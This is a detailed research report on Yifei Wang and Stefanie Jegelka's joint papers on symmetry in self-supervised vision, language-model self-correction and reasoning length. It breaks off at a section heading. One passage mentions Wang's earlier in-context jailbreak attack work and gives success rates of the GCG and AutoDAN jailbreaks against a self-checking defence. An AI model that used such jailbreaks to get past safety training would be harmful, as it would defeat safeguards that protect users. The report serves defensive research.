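# Yifei Wang's research with Stefanie Jegelka at MIT

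## The two researchers and their starting point, 2023 to early 2024

Yifei Wang and Stefanie Jegelka are machine learning researchers whose joint papers date from 2024 onwards. Wang joined MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) in December 2023 as a postdoctoral researcher with Jegelka. Most of their joint papers deal with representations, also called embeddings, which are the lists of numbers into which a model turns an image, a sentence or other input. They began with image models and symmetry, also studied how language models correct themselves and reason, and by 2025 had turned to embeddings that take little memory to store and little computation to search.

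### Careers

Wang's student page at Peking University, *Yifei Wang*, lists a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics (2013 to 2017), two years as a master's student in machine perception, and doctoral study in applied mathematics from 2019. He finished the doctorate in 2023 under Yisen Wang, Jiansheng Yang and Zhouchen Lin, according to his homepage as of April 2024.

MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Student and Postdoctoral Profile Book*, a directory for companies that might hire from the laboratory, gives December 2025 as the end of Wang's postdoc. The edition covers 2024–2025, so the date was a forecast, but it seems to have been about right. In February 2026, *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) listed Wang's affiliation as Amazon AGI SF Lab, with a footnote explaining that the work took place at MIT before he joined Amazon. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (Xie, Wen and colleagues,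 2026) carried the same footnote in March 2026 and is the latest dated record of his position. Both papers therefore belong to the MIT period.

At least two other researchers share the name Yifei Wang. One, at Biogen, has a doctorate from Brandeis and works on graph neural networks and drug discovery. The other, at Georgia Tech, works on computational biology and data science. The papers covered here also have co-authors with similar names. Yisen Wang, the Peking adviser, appears frequently, and Chenyu Wang and Yifan Wang each appear once.

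Jegelka studied bioinformatics in Tübingen, completed a doctorate at Tübingen and ETH Zurich in 2012, and spent two years at Berkeley before joining the MIT faculty. In *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2022*, the Humboldt Foundation credits her above all with work on graph neural networks, which are models whose input is a set of points and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Much of her work is about when these networks' predictions remain accurate on data unlike their training data. On her own page, *Stefanie Jegelka*, she describes a broader programme of using mathematical structure in machine learning for discrete problems, robustness and scaling.

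Jegelka has since moved mainly to Germany. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021) announced her Humboldt Professorship in November 2021, and MCML's *Humboldt Professorship for Stefanie Jegelka and Suvrit Sra* (2024) reported it in May 2024. Her own page lists her as a Humboldt Professor in Munich and a visiting professor at MIT, where she previously held a tenured post. The MIT EECS department's page, *Stefanie Jegelka*, still lists her as an associate professor. Her own account is probably more accurate, and it fits the papers, which give her both a Munich and an MIT address from May 2024.

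### Interests in early 2024

On his April 2024 homepage Wang put his work under one aim, to understand foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications) in theory and to design them on principle. He named three areas:

- Self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data by solving a task made from the data itself. Wang wanted to know why the existing methods work and how to design better ones.
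- Adversarial learning, the study of inputs that someone has built to make a model fail. Here Wang wrote about language models in particular. They need guardrails against abuse, and he was looking at "when existing alignment measures will fail" and at how to build models that withstand attack.
- Neural architectures, meaning the inner workings of transformers (the networks behind most language models) and of graph neural networks.

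Wang was already interested in the safety of language models before any of the joint papers appeared. He noted that Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking extended In-context Attack, his earlier work with colleagues on getting language models past their safety training.

Wang's homepage lists 37 papers from 2020 to 2024. Eleven are about adversarial attacks, robustness or backdoors, largely in image models, and seven are about learning on graphs, which is Jegelka's own field. Most of the rest are about self-supervised learning, particularly contrastive learning. One of those, *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024), has a training objective that the sparse-embedding papers used a year later. The CSAIL profile book, compiled somewhat after the homepage, lists self-supervised learning, alignment and neural representations as his keywords. It doesn't explain "alignment", so it is hard to tell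 how much of a change the word marks.

Jegelka's group was already interested in symmetry when Wang arrived. A February 2024 news item on her MIT department page reports that exploiting the symmetry in a dataset can reduce the data a network needs for training. Behrooz Tahmasebi, one of her doctoral students, listed invariances as a research interest in the same CSAIL profile book. Wang and Jegelka's first joint paper combined contrastive learning, Wang's background, with symmetry.

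### The joint papers and who wrote them

The main papers, by the date of their release, are these:

- May 2024: Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024), *In-Context Symmetries*, on image representations that adapt to a task from a few examples. Sharut Gupta, Chenyu Wang and Yifei Wang share first authorship, followed by Tommi Jaakkola and Jegelka.
- May 2024: Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, on how a language model can improve an answer by criticising it. Yifei Wang and Yuyang Wu share first authorship, followed by Zeming Wei, Jegelka and Yisen Wang.
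- November 2024: Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, on why a model learns about the content of images by guessing how someone rotated them. Yifei Wang and Kaiwen Hu share first authorship, followed by Gupta, Ziyu Ye, Yisen Wang and Jegelka.
- February 2025: Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *When More is Less*, on the best length for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. The authors are Yuyang Wu, Yifei Wang, Ye, Tianqi Du, Jegelka and Yisen Wang.
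- March 2025: *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), on sparse embeddings, long vectors in which only a few entries are non-zero. Tiansheng Wen is the first author.
- February 2026: Guo and colleagues' *CSRv2*, which pushes such embeddings down to two or four non-zero entries. Lixuan Guo, Yifei Wang and Wen share first authorship, and Jegelka is one of five further authors.
- March 2026: Xie and colleagues' *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, which moves the same idea inside the language model. Yan Xie and Wen share first authorship; Jegelka is next to last and Yifei Wang last.

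Yifei Wang and Jegelka wrote these seven papers with other researchers, and only *In-Context Symmetries* comes entirely from MIT and Munich. Yisen Wang is on three of the papers (self-correction, equivariance and chain of thought), each of which has a Peking student as first or equal first author. The three sparsity papers come largely from a different set of collaborators, at Xidian University in China and Stony Brook University in New York, and Wen is on all three. Yifei Wang is first or equal first author on four of the seven papers. On the attention paper he is last author and one of two corresponding authors, which in machine learning usually means a supervising role. Jegelka is listed at or near the end of the author lists, the usual place for a senior researcher.

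Authorship can also differ between versions of one paper. ML Anthology's index entry *Wu, Yuyang* lists a 2025 workshop version of the chain-of-thought paper with five authors. Ye is not among them, but is an author of the May 2025 revision of the online version and of the version presented at ICLR 2026. Readers cannot tell from an equal-contribution mark who had which idea, so they cannot separate Wang's share from Jegelka's or anyone else's.

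### Basic concepts, with one photograph

An encoder is the part of a network that computes representations. Given a photograph of a red tulip, it produces a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers. In self-supervised learning, the photograph has no label identifying it as a tulip, so the training signal has to come from the photograph itself. The usual way to get one is to change the picture at random, which is called augmentation. For example, one copy of the tulip might be rotated a quarter turn and another shifted in colour from red to blue. In the notation of Wang, Hu and colleagues, a raw image X̄ and a random augmentation A produce the altered image X, and the encoder F produces the representation Z = F(X).

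Contrastive learning uses two altered copies of the same photograph. Training pulls their representations z₁ and z₂ together and pushes the representations of other photographs away. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

loss = −ln [ exp(z₁·z₂) / ( exp(z₁·z₂) + Σ exp(z₁·zⱼ) ) ],

where the dot product z₁·z₂ measures how similar two vectors are and the sum runs over the other photographs. (Many versions also divide each similarity by a constant, the temperature.) Suppose there is only one other photograph, a dog. If the two tulips have similarity 2 and the tulip and the dog have similarity 0, the loss is about 0.13. Now suppose the encoder cheats and gives every picture the same vector. The two tulips match perfectly, but so do the tulip and the dog, and the loss rises to ln 2, about 0.69. Without the pushing apart, as Wang, Hu and colleagues point out, that useless constant answer would be optimal.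 InfoNCE turns up in all three strands of the joint work. Even the self-correction paper treats it as a special case of the ranking objective that it studies.

If an encoder has learned to match the red tulip with the blue one, its representation is invariant to recolouring, meaning that the vector stays the same, or nearly so, when the colour changes. Equivariance is a more general property. *EquiMod* (2022) relates the two by pairing each transformation t of an image x with a map u_t on representations, so that F(t(x)) = u_t(F(x)), where F is the encoder. Rotating the photograph then changes its vector in a predictable way. Invariance is the trivial case in which u_t leaves every vector unchanged.

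The joint papers use "equivariance" more loosely, for any representation that reveals which transformation was applied. They do this because the strict mathematical definition covers only transformations that are reversible and combine properly, as two quarter turns make a half turn. Turning the tulip grey is not reversible, because the red is lost, so strict equivariance to it has no clear definition, as Gupta and colleagues note. But the loose sense is weaker, because a vector can encode the angle of the photograph without changing in any orderly way as the photograph turns.

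Which property is better depends on the task. Gupta and colleagues observe that colour is mostly a distraction when recognising a chair but matters a great deal when telling flowers apart, and that reading an analogue clock requires attending to rotation. Choosing the augmentations before training therefore in effect decides which later tasks the representation will suit.

Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the rotation of the tulip, with four equally likely values: 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Before anyone looks at the representation, the uncertainty (entropy) H(A) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle the angle. The mutual information between rotation and representation is

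I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If Z gives the angle away completely, nothing remains and I(A;Z) is 2 bits. If Z is invariant to rotation, all the uncertainty remains and I(A;Z) is 0. A representation that shows only whether the tulip is lying on its side or standing on its axis scores 1 bit. The same formula works for any pair of variables, for example the representation and the class C of the object in the picture ("tulip", "rose").

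The raw pixels already contain all the photograph's information about the species, so an encoder can lose information but not add any. It can make the information easier to use, but Shannon's standard measure, used here, does not capture that benefit. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore extend their analysis to 𝒱-information, a variant that accounts for limited computing power.

Researchers use a linear probe to test how easily information can be read from a representation. They freeze the encoder, feed it labelled photographs, and train only a linear classifier on the vectors it outputs. If the classifier can tell tulips from roses, the representation encodes the species in a form that is easy to read. Probe scores need a baseline because even an untrained encoder can beat chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Wang, Hu and colleagues got 34% from an encoder with random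 weights, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In-context learning comes from language models. A model receives a few queries with their answers in its input, followed by a new query, and adapts to the task without any change to its weights. Gupta and colleagues applied this to images. In the tulip example, the input would contain several pairs of photographs, before and after a rotation, with the angle given for each pair. The model should learn from these pairs that rotation matters for the present task and keep it in the representation. It should learn to ignore rotation if the same pairs are given without the angles.

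## Symmetry in self-supervised vision models, 2024

### Why guessing a rotation teaches a model about objects

RotNet, a self-supervised method from 2018, rotates each photograph by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random and trains a network to predict the angle. The resulting encoder is useful for recognising objects, even though the angle A is chosen independently of the picture and so carries no information about its class C, such as tulip or rose (I(A;C) = 0). Wang, Hu and colleagues wanted to know why the network learns about the class anyway.

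Their answer is an effect that statisticians call explaining away. Two independent causes become dependent once someone has observed their common effect. Rain and a damaged road can each lead to a car accident, and knowing about one is normally no help in guessing the other. But if there has been an accident and it was raining, a damaged road becomes a less likely culprit. The rotated photograph X is likewise a common effect of the angle A and the object C. Anyone who recognises the tulip in it knows which way up tulips grow, and can work out the angle. In symbols,

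I(A;C|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,C) > 0.

Knowing an image's class removes some of the uncertainty about the angle that remains after seeing the image. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this the synergy between the two tasks. They prove that it is positive for almost all probability distributions that fit their causal diagram, in which class and angle are separate causes of the image. They also prove that adding class features to a representation almost always makes the angle strictly easier to predict. Encoding the class can therefore help a network trained only to predict angles, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find these features.

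A toy model in the paper makes the synergy easy to compute. Let the "image" be a single number, X = A + λC, where λ sets how strongly the class shows. With two equally likely values each for A and C, there are four cases:

| A | C | X if λ = 1 | X if λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If λ is 1, then half of the time X equals 1 and A could be either 0 or 1. That is one bit of uncertainty in half of the cases, so H(A|X) is half a bit. Knowing C as well as X determines A, so the synergy is also half a bit. If λ is 2, every combination of A and C gives a different value of X. X alone then determines A, so C adds nothing and the synergy is zero. The paper proves that λ = 1 maximizes the synergy for any number of values, and that the synergy increases with the number of values of A. With four values of A and two of C, it rises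 to three quarters of a bit.

I(A;C|X) cannot exceed H(C|X), the uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the image. A tulip in a sharp photograph is recognisable at any angle, so H(C|X) is close to zero and the synergy must be too, a problem the toy model hides. The "almost all" in the proof excludes such cases, but they are probably common in image recognition. The explanation still holds if one conditions on the representation Z instead of the image, because an early encoder may not have recorded the species yet. It also holds under 𝒱-information, where a label can make the angle easier to compute even if the pixels already determine it. But the paper advises maximising I(A;C|X), which is not quite the right quantity.

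### Which transformations work

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 using seven prediction tasks. Four tasks were to detect a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a conversion to grey or an inversion of colours. The other three were to identify which of four rotations, four levels of blur or 24 arrangements of the picture's quarters (the jigsaw task) had been applied. A linear probe then measured how well the object classes could be predicted from the network's features. Only rotation and vertical flip gave more than 60% accuracy, while the other five tasks gave little more than the 34% from an encoder with random weights.

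The paper explains the pattern with three principles. The first is that the transformation must be lossy, meaning that the altered image doesn't fully reveal which transformation was applied. In an extreme case, suppose someone appends the angle to the image as an extra number. A linear encoder could be perfectly equivariant just by copying that number, but the encoder would be useless for classification. Grey conversion and jigsaw come close to this, since the network learned to detect them very quickly and didn't need class information to do so.

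The second principle is class relevance, which means that knowing the class must help detect the transformation. Horizontal flips and blur remained hard to detect throughout training, even when the researchers fed class information into the representation. This makes sense for flips, because cars, for example, face left about as often as they face right.

The third is shortcut pruning. Colour or texture might also reveal the angle, and networks tend to learn such features first, so training should corrupt them with strong augmentation.

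The first two principles fit the seven results well, but the researchers had already seen those results. Wang, Hu and colleagues also suggest that rotation and vertical flip work because they move pixels around, whereas grey conversion only changes pixel values. This conjecture fits less well, because horizontal flip and jigsaw also move pixels around and both failed. The number of possible answers also predicts little across tasks, since vertical flip worked with two and jigsaw failed with 24.

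A more direct test varied the amount of class information and measured how well the network predicted rotations. One version trained the network on the true class labels alongside the angles, while another trained it to predict angles while making its representation as useless as possible for a classifier. Adding class information improved rotation accuracy slightly, and removing it hurt by a larger margin, as the theory predicts. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers chose the weights on the class term (0.5 for adding, 9 for removing) to make the effect visible, and a penalty nine times as heavy as the main loss could damage much besides class information. There are also no error bars, so the slight improvement could be noise. The paper's appendix proposes estimating the synergy as the gap between plain training and training with labels, and by that measure the synergy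 is small.

### A network with rotation built in

The largest gains in the paper came from changing the network. A rotation-equivariant ResNet-18 has layers that are equivariant to quarter turns in the strict sense. It still has to guess the angle, since it never sees the original picture. With rotation guessing as the only training task and about the same number of parameters, the class accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

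| Augmentation | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.92% | 72.32% |
| Crop and flip | 57.32% | 82.54% |
| Strong (SimCLR's set) | 59.06% | 82.26% |

SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, uses augmentations that include heavy colour changes. In discussing shortcut pruning, Wang, Hu and colleagues credit these augmentations with bringing rotation guessing to 82.26%, close to SimCLR's own 89.49%. Their tables don't support this. Strong augmentation adds about two points for the ordinary network, and the other 23 points come from the equivariant network, which does just as well with mild augmentation. On CIFAR-100, strong augmentation lowers the equivariant network's score from 49.47% with crops and flips to 37.11%. So the third principle has little support here, and the suggestion that equivariance alone could compete with contrastive learning depends on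 the architecture. It would help to know how an untrained equivariant network scores, but the 34% baseline is for the ordinary one.

The paper offers a theorem to explain why better rotation guessing goes with better classification. As printed, it reads I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;C) − I(X;A|C). The minus sign is a mistake. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;A,C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;A|C) ≤ I(Z;C) + I(X;A|C),

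and the paper's own proof leads to the same plus sign. The toy model confirms it. With λ = 1 and Z = X, both I(Z;A) and I(Z;C) are half a bit and I(X;A|C) is one bit, so the printed version would require ½ ≤ −½.

The corrected bound is much weaker. If the image and the class together determine the angle, as class relevance requires, then I(X;A|C) equals H(A), the total uncertainty about the angle. I(Z;A) can never exceed H(A), so the bound holds even for a representation with no class information. The gains from the equivariant network are large, but this theorem doesn't explain them.

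*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another joint paper with Jegelka, studies an alternative to equivariant layers for getting exact symmetry, which is to map every input to a standard form before the network sees it. If all rotated copies of a picture become the same upright picture, any network that follows is automatically invariant. Another approach, frame averaging, runs the network on a selected set of transformed copies (the frame) and averages the outputs. The paper proves that for every frame there is a set of standard forms that gives the same average and is never larger. The set can be smaller because frames can contain duplicates. If a graph has m identical nodes, a frame can contain m! reorderings that all produce the same graph, and frame averaging counts each of them. On one set of test graphs, removing duplicates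 reduced the average size of the set 360-fold, but it still had about 10²¹ members and required sampling. The same reasoning settled an open question about SignNet, a network for eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary. SignNet cannot represent every function with the required symmetries because it handles each eigenvector separately and loses how their signs relate. The paper's results concern graphs and eigenvectors, not photographs, and the practical gains were modest. On ZINC, a set of molecules, the new method had an error of 0.118, compared with 0.121 for SignNet.

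### ContextSSL: choosing the symmetry from examples

All these methods fix the symmetry before or during training. Six months before the equivariance paper, Gupta and colleagues had introduced a more flexible method, ContextSSL, which trains one model that becomes sensitive to rotation or to colour depending on the examples in its input.

Each example is a triplet (x, a, y) of an image, a transformation and the transformed image. The researchers borrowed this format from world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Here the action is the transformation. Suppose that both the angle and the colour change between x and y, but a lists only the angle. The model can use a to predict the new angle but not the new colour, so it does best to represent rotation and leave colour out. Setting a to zero trains the model to be invariant to everything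 that changed.

An encoder turns the images into vectors, and a small transformer of the GPT-2 type reads the sequence of triplets. Let Kᵢ be the context before triplet i, and h the transformer's output. The loss is

Σᵢ −ln [ exp(h(xᵢ,aᵢ|Kᵢ)·h(yᵢ|Kᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(h(xᵢ,aᵢ|Kᵢ)·h(yⱼ|Kⱼ)/τ) ] + β Σᵢ (tᵢ − g(xᵢ,aᵢ))².

The first part of the loss is InfoNCE with a context and a temperature τ. The correct match for (xᵢ, aᵢ) is yᵢ, and the other results in the sequence are incorrect matches. The second part, with weight β, trains an auxiliary network g to predict tᵢ, the settings that produced yᵢ (for example, its absolute angle).

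Training fails without a mask on the context, because the model can take two shortcuts. First, a transformer processes its input in order, so when it reaches yᵢ it already has xᵢ and aᵢ and could copy them. ContextSSL therefore hides xᵢ and aᵢ from yᵢ. Second, the correct answer shares its context with the query and the wrong answers don't, so the model could match contexts and ignore the images. To prevent this, ContextSSL also hides earlier pairs at random, with a probability of 90%. With this random masking, a long run of rotation examples removed almost all of the model's colour information. Without it, the colour score fell only from 0.981 to 0.807, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

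The auxiliary predictor prevents a different failure, in which the model gets a low contrastive loss by ignoring a and becoming invariant to everything, like an ordinary contrastive encoder. This happened when the researchers removed the predictor. Classification remained at about 81%, but colour prediction was no better than guessing the average, and the context made no difference.

The main test used 3DIEBench, a set of rendered 3D objects with known rotation and colour. It measured R², the share of the variation in angle or colour that a predictor can recover from the representations of two views. Each example fills two positions in the context, so a context of length 126 holds 63 examples.

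| Examples show | Measured | Length 0 | Length 2 | Length 14 | Length 126 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | Rotation R² | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| Rotation | Colour R² | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Colour | Rotation R² | 0.735 | 0.614 | 0.389 | 0.344 |
| Colour | Colour R² | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

With no context, the model keeps both properties, and seven examples are enough to remove nearly all the colour information. This is the paper's most convincing result because it comes from one set of weights, whereas SIE, an earlier equivariant method, needs a separate training run for each symmetry. SIE keeps less of the wanted property (0.671 for rotation) than ContextSSL, but it also leaves less of the unwanted one (0.011 for colour and 0.304 for rotation). Gupta and colleagues are therefore only half right about SIE when they describe the earlier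 methods as much worse at both equivariance and invariance.

Rotation is harder to remove than colour. In a second test, the predictor had to find an object's orientation from a single image instead of the difference between two. Colour examples reduced the rotation R² only from 0.838 to 0.685. Most of the information about orientation remained, so "invariant to rotation" is too strong.

Flexibility seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. ContextSSL classified 80.4% of the objects correctly, compared with 85.3% for SimCLR. Most of the drop probably comes from the transformer, because SimCLR with the same transformer and full context got 81.0%. The paper gives a single classification score for both kinds of context, so this test doesn't show that choosing the right symmetry helps the model recognise objects.

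A supervised variant comes closer to showing a benefit. The researchers added 10 to every class label when the context was about rotation, so the correct label depended on the context. With no examples, the model scored 8.9% on the colour version and 73.5% on the rotation version. It could evidently recognise the objects but had to guess which set of labels applied. A single example raised both scores to over 82%.

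### What the benchmarks leave open, and later work

Flowers and clocks motivated ContextSSL, but the experiments include neither. 3DIEBench consists of small synthetic images with exact values for every rotation and colour, which ordinary photographs lack. The encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the results don't show what the method would learn from scratch.

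The adaptation was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the researchers applied crops, blur and colour changes themselves. Crop examples lowered the blur R² from 0.920 to 0.624 at length 14, but it rose to 0.694 by length 126. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the mask, which hid 90% of pairs during training, so the model rarely saw a long context. The method needs the mask to work, but the mask also limits how much it can gain from more examples. They also acknowledge that they studied only hand-made transformations, not naturally occurring symmetries.

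Later researchers have mostly used other methods to pursue the same goal. *seq-JEPA* (2025) returns to a fixed set of transformations and learns an invariant and an equivariant representation at the same time. It needs no separate loss for equivariance, and the later task can use whichever representation suits it. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), a study of how in-context learning emerges in world models, cites ContextSSL.

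In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of hand-made transformations. They argue that methods that give the model the augmentation settings fail when nobody knows what changed between two images. Their method, AdaSSL, infers the change from the pair itself and penalises the inferred description for containing too much information. On rendered teapots, it recovered the underlying factors with an R² of up to 0.93, compared with 0.82 for ordinary contrastive learning on the same pairs. On celebrity photographs paired by person, it scored only slightly higher than contrastive learning with strong augmentation (an F1 score of 0.601 against 0.597). Neither test included ContextSSL, so it is unclear how much an explicit list of transformations helps when one is available.

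*Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also found a tension between equivariance and accuracy, at a larger scale. It adds an equivariance term to established invariant methods and tests them on ImageNet. Applying the term to later layers made the representation more equivariant but lowered classification accuracy, so the paper proposes encouraging equivariance in an earlier layer and leaving the final layer invariant.

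## Self-correction and the length of reasoning in language models, 2024 to 2026

Wang and Jegelka's joint work included language models from the start. The self-correction paper appeared in May 2024, the same month as ContextSSL, and both are about in-context learning. Wang and Jegelka worked on both language and images for the rest of 2024. In February 2025 they released two papers about language models, and language became their main subject.

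### Self-correction as in-context alignment

A language model can draft an answer, criticise the draft and write a new one. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this helps when the criticism comes from the model itself. Wang and colleagues asked how it could work. They describe each round as a triplet (x, y, r) of a query, an answer and a critic's score. The critic may be a person, a program or the model. Developers align chatbots with human preferences by using the same kind of data to change the model's weights. In self-correction the triplets are only part of the model's input, so Wang and colleagues call the process in-context alignment.

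The theory replaces language with a small numerical problem. The transformer has to guess a vector, and it sees only answers that may be wrong, with their scores. Suppose there are two answers and y₁ has the higher score. If g is the current guess, the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, puts the probability that y₁ is the better answer at

P = exp(−‖g − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖g − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖g − y₂‖²)].

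One step of gradient descent on −ln P, with step size η, moves the guess by

2η [y₁ − (P·y₁ + (1 − P)·y₂)],

which is towards the better answer and away from a weighted average of the two. For example, let the guess be 4, the answers 3 and 5, and η 0.1. The average is 4. If the critic prefers 3, the guess moves to 3.8, and if the critic prefers 5 it moves to 4.2. A mistaken critic therefore does as much harm as an accurate one does good.

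Wang and colleagues prove that a single attention layer with two heads can carry out exactly this step. One head picks the highest-scoring answer, and the other computes the average. To rank N answers, their construction needs N − 1 transformer blocks, each with three heads and a feed-forward network. Each block finds the best remaining answer and hides it from the next block.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also concerns improving a ranking score, not reaching the truth. With two answers, −ln P keeps falling as the guess moves further in the direction of the better one, so enough steps would carry the guess past 3 and then ever further away.

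Small transformers trained on this problem behaved much as expected from the construction. They did badly with one head, with linear instead of softmax attention, or without feed-forward networks. Five layers were too few for 20 answers, and the benefit of extra depth tapered off after 15 layers. Replacing some of the scores with random numbers raised the error.

Wang and colleagues tested a procedure called Checking-as-Context (CaC), in which a model answers a question, checks its answer and answers again, on two open chat models, Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat. The questions came from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. CaC reduced bias in most categories, though Llama2 did slightly worse on physical appearance. Vicuna improved more in categories where its checks were more accurate (p < 0.05).

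The same procedure also worked as a defence against jailbreaks, which Wang had studied before he came to MIT. Models could nearly always recognise a harmful answer when asked to check it. The table shows how often three published attacks succeeded on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model and defence | GCG, individual | GCG, transfer | AutoDAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, none | 95% | 90% | 91% |
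| Vicuna, hand-picked safe examples (ICD) | 4% | 17% | 86% |
| Vicuna, CaC | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama2, none | 38% | 41% | 12% |
| Llama2, CaC | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Llama2, simpler defences also cut the attack success rate to 0%, so only the Vicuna results show an advantage for CaC. A model that refused every request would also score 0%, so a defence needs to be tested on harmless requests too. The attacks are older than the defence, and an attacker who also targeted the checking step might do better.

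Model size and the number of rounds limit self-correction. A model with 1.8 billion parameters could not correct itself on BBQ even when the researchers supplied the true critique. Vicuna benefited from up to three rounds when given true critiques, but got worse after about one round when it used its own.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, by Xinyi Wu, Yifei Wang, Stefanie Jegelka and Ali Jadbabaie (2025), analyses how adding layers can bias a model towards early tokens. In most language models each token, a word or piece of a word, can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Suppose three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything they can see. After one layer the first token supplies a third of the third token's content. After two layers it supplies 61%, because the second token has by then absorbed some of the first. The paper proves that this share approaches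 100% as layers accumulate, regardless of what the text is about. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this bias, so the most influential position can lie between the first token and the most recent one. In small synthetic retrieval tasks, deeper networks did favour early positions more. The analysis covers only attention and omits the residual connections that carry each token's own content forward in real transformers.

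### Accuracy rises and then falls with length

In *When More Is Less*, Wu and colleagues studied how many steps a chain of thought should have. They found that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of steps grows. Each step is too hard when there are too few of them, but every added step is another chance to make a mistake.

Their most controlled test uses addition. Each problem is a nested sum in which only the last digit counts, such as 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), which has four additions. A marker before the solution sets how many additions the model performs per step. At one per step, the solution is 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0, 5 + 0 = 5. At two per step, the solution is (2 + 1) + 3 = 6, 5 + (4 + 6) = 5. The second solution has half as many steps, but each step is harder.

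Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with five to nine layers on problems of 12 to 80 additions, with one to twelve additions per step. The best number of steps rose with the number of additions and fell as the models got larger. Models tend to write more when they are struggling, which affects most data on reasoning length, but these results avoid that problem because a marker sets the length.

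Length is harder to control in ordinary language models. To vary it in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers put eight worked examples in the input, at one of three levels of complexity. They drew 20 answers per level for each question, 60 in total, and counted each line of an answer as a step. Larger models did best with shorter chains on MATH (competition problems) and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). Chains of the best length were clearly more accurate than the longest ones.

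The best reasoning length was longer for harder questions, with difficulty measured by the share of wrong answers. On MMLU the correlation was 0.48 for the 1.5B model, 0.39 for 7B, 0.31 for 32B and 0.35 for 72B. On MATH it ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models. The trend is consistent, but difficulty accounts for only about 9% to 23% of the variation. Some of the rest is probably noise, because each question's best length is estimated from only 60 answers spread over many lengths. The comparisons between model sizes also use only 30 questions per group.

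### A formula for the best length

Wu and colleagues explain the inverted U with a short mathematical model. In it, T is the number of additions, N is the number of steps, M is the language model's capability, and C is a constant for the hardest problems it trained on. At each step, the language model writes out a sub-question and then answers it.

A sub-question with T/N additions contains 2T/N + 1 numbers and plus signs per step, so all N sub-questions together contain 2T + N symbols. If the model gets each symbol wrong with probability T/C, it writes them all correctly with probability (1 − T/C)^(2T+N). The part with exponent 2T doesn't depend on the number of steps, and the paper calls it α. The model gets each sub-answer wrong with probability T/(NM), which is lower for smaller steps and stronger models. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so

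A(N) = α (1 − T/C)^N (1 − T/(NM))^N.

To find the best N, set the derivative of ln A(N) to zero. With u = T/(NM), this gives

ln(1 − T/C) + ln(1 − u) + u/(1 − u) = 0.

Substituting B = 1/(1 − u) turns this into −B·e^(−B) = −(1 − T/C)/e. The Lambert W function solves equations of the form w·e^w = x, and because B is greater than 1 the solution lies on its lower branch, W₋₁. So −B = Z, and

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e).

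The theorem in the main text contains a misprint in the argument of W₋₁, and the misprinted form has no real solution. The proof in the appendix gives the correct argument.

To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, let α = 1, T = 10, M = 23 and C = 10,000.

| Steps | All sub-questions right | All sub-answers right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.641 | 0.635 |
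| 100 | 0.905 | 0.647 | 0.585 |

The best length is 10 steps. Doubling M halves it to 5, and doubling T raises it to about 14. When T is much smaller than C, the formula is close to N* ≈ √(TC/2)/M, so the best length grows only with the square root of difficulty. (With the paper's own α, every accuracy in the table would be 2% lower and the peak would stay where it is.)

The values in the third column can never exceed e^(−T/M), here 0.647, however finely the model divides the problem, because ten steps with a tenth of the error each have almost as much total error as one big step. In one of the paper's experiments, a model using five steps reached 96% accuracy on problems of 24 additions. The formula would allow that only if M were at least 588, but then a single step would also be about 96% accurate. The formula gets the directions of the effects right but doesn't account for how much chain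 of thought helps.

An appendix relaxes the assumptions about errors but proves weaker theorems. For general error rates, it proves that a lower bound on the best reasoning length changes with task difficulty and model capability, though the best length itself may not. For random error rates, it proves that an upper bound on accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

### Reinforcement learning and voting

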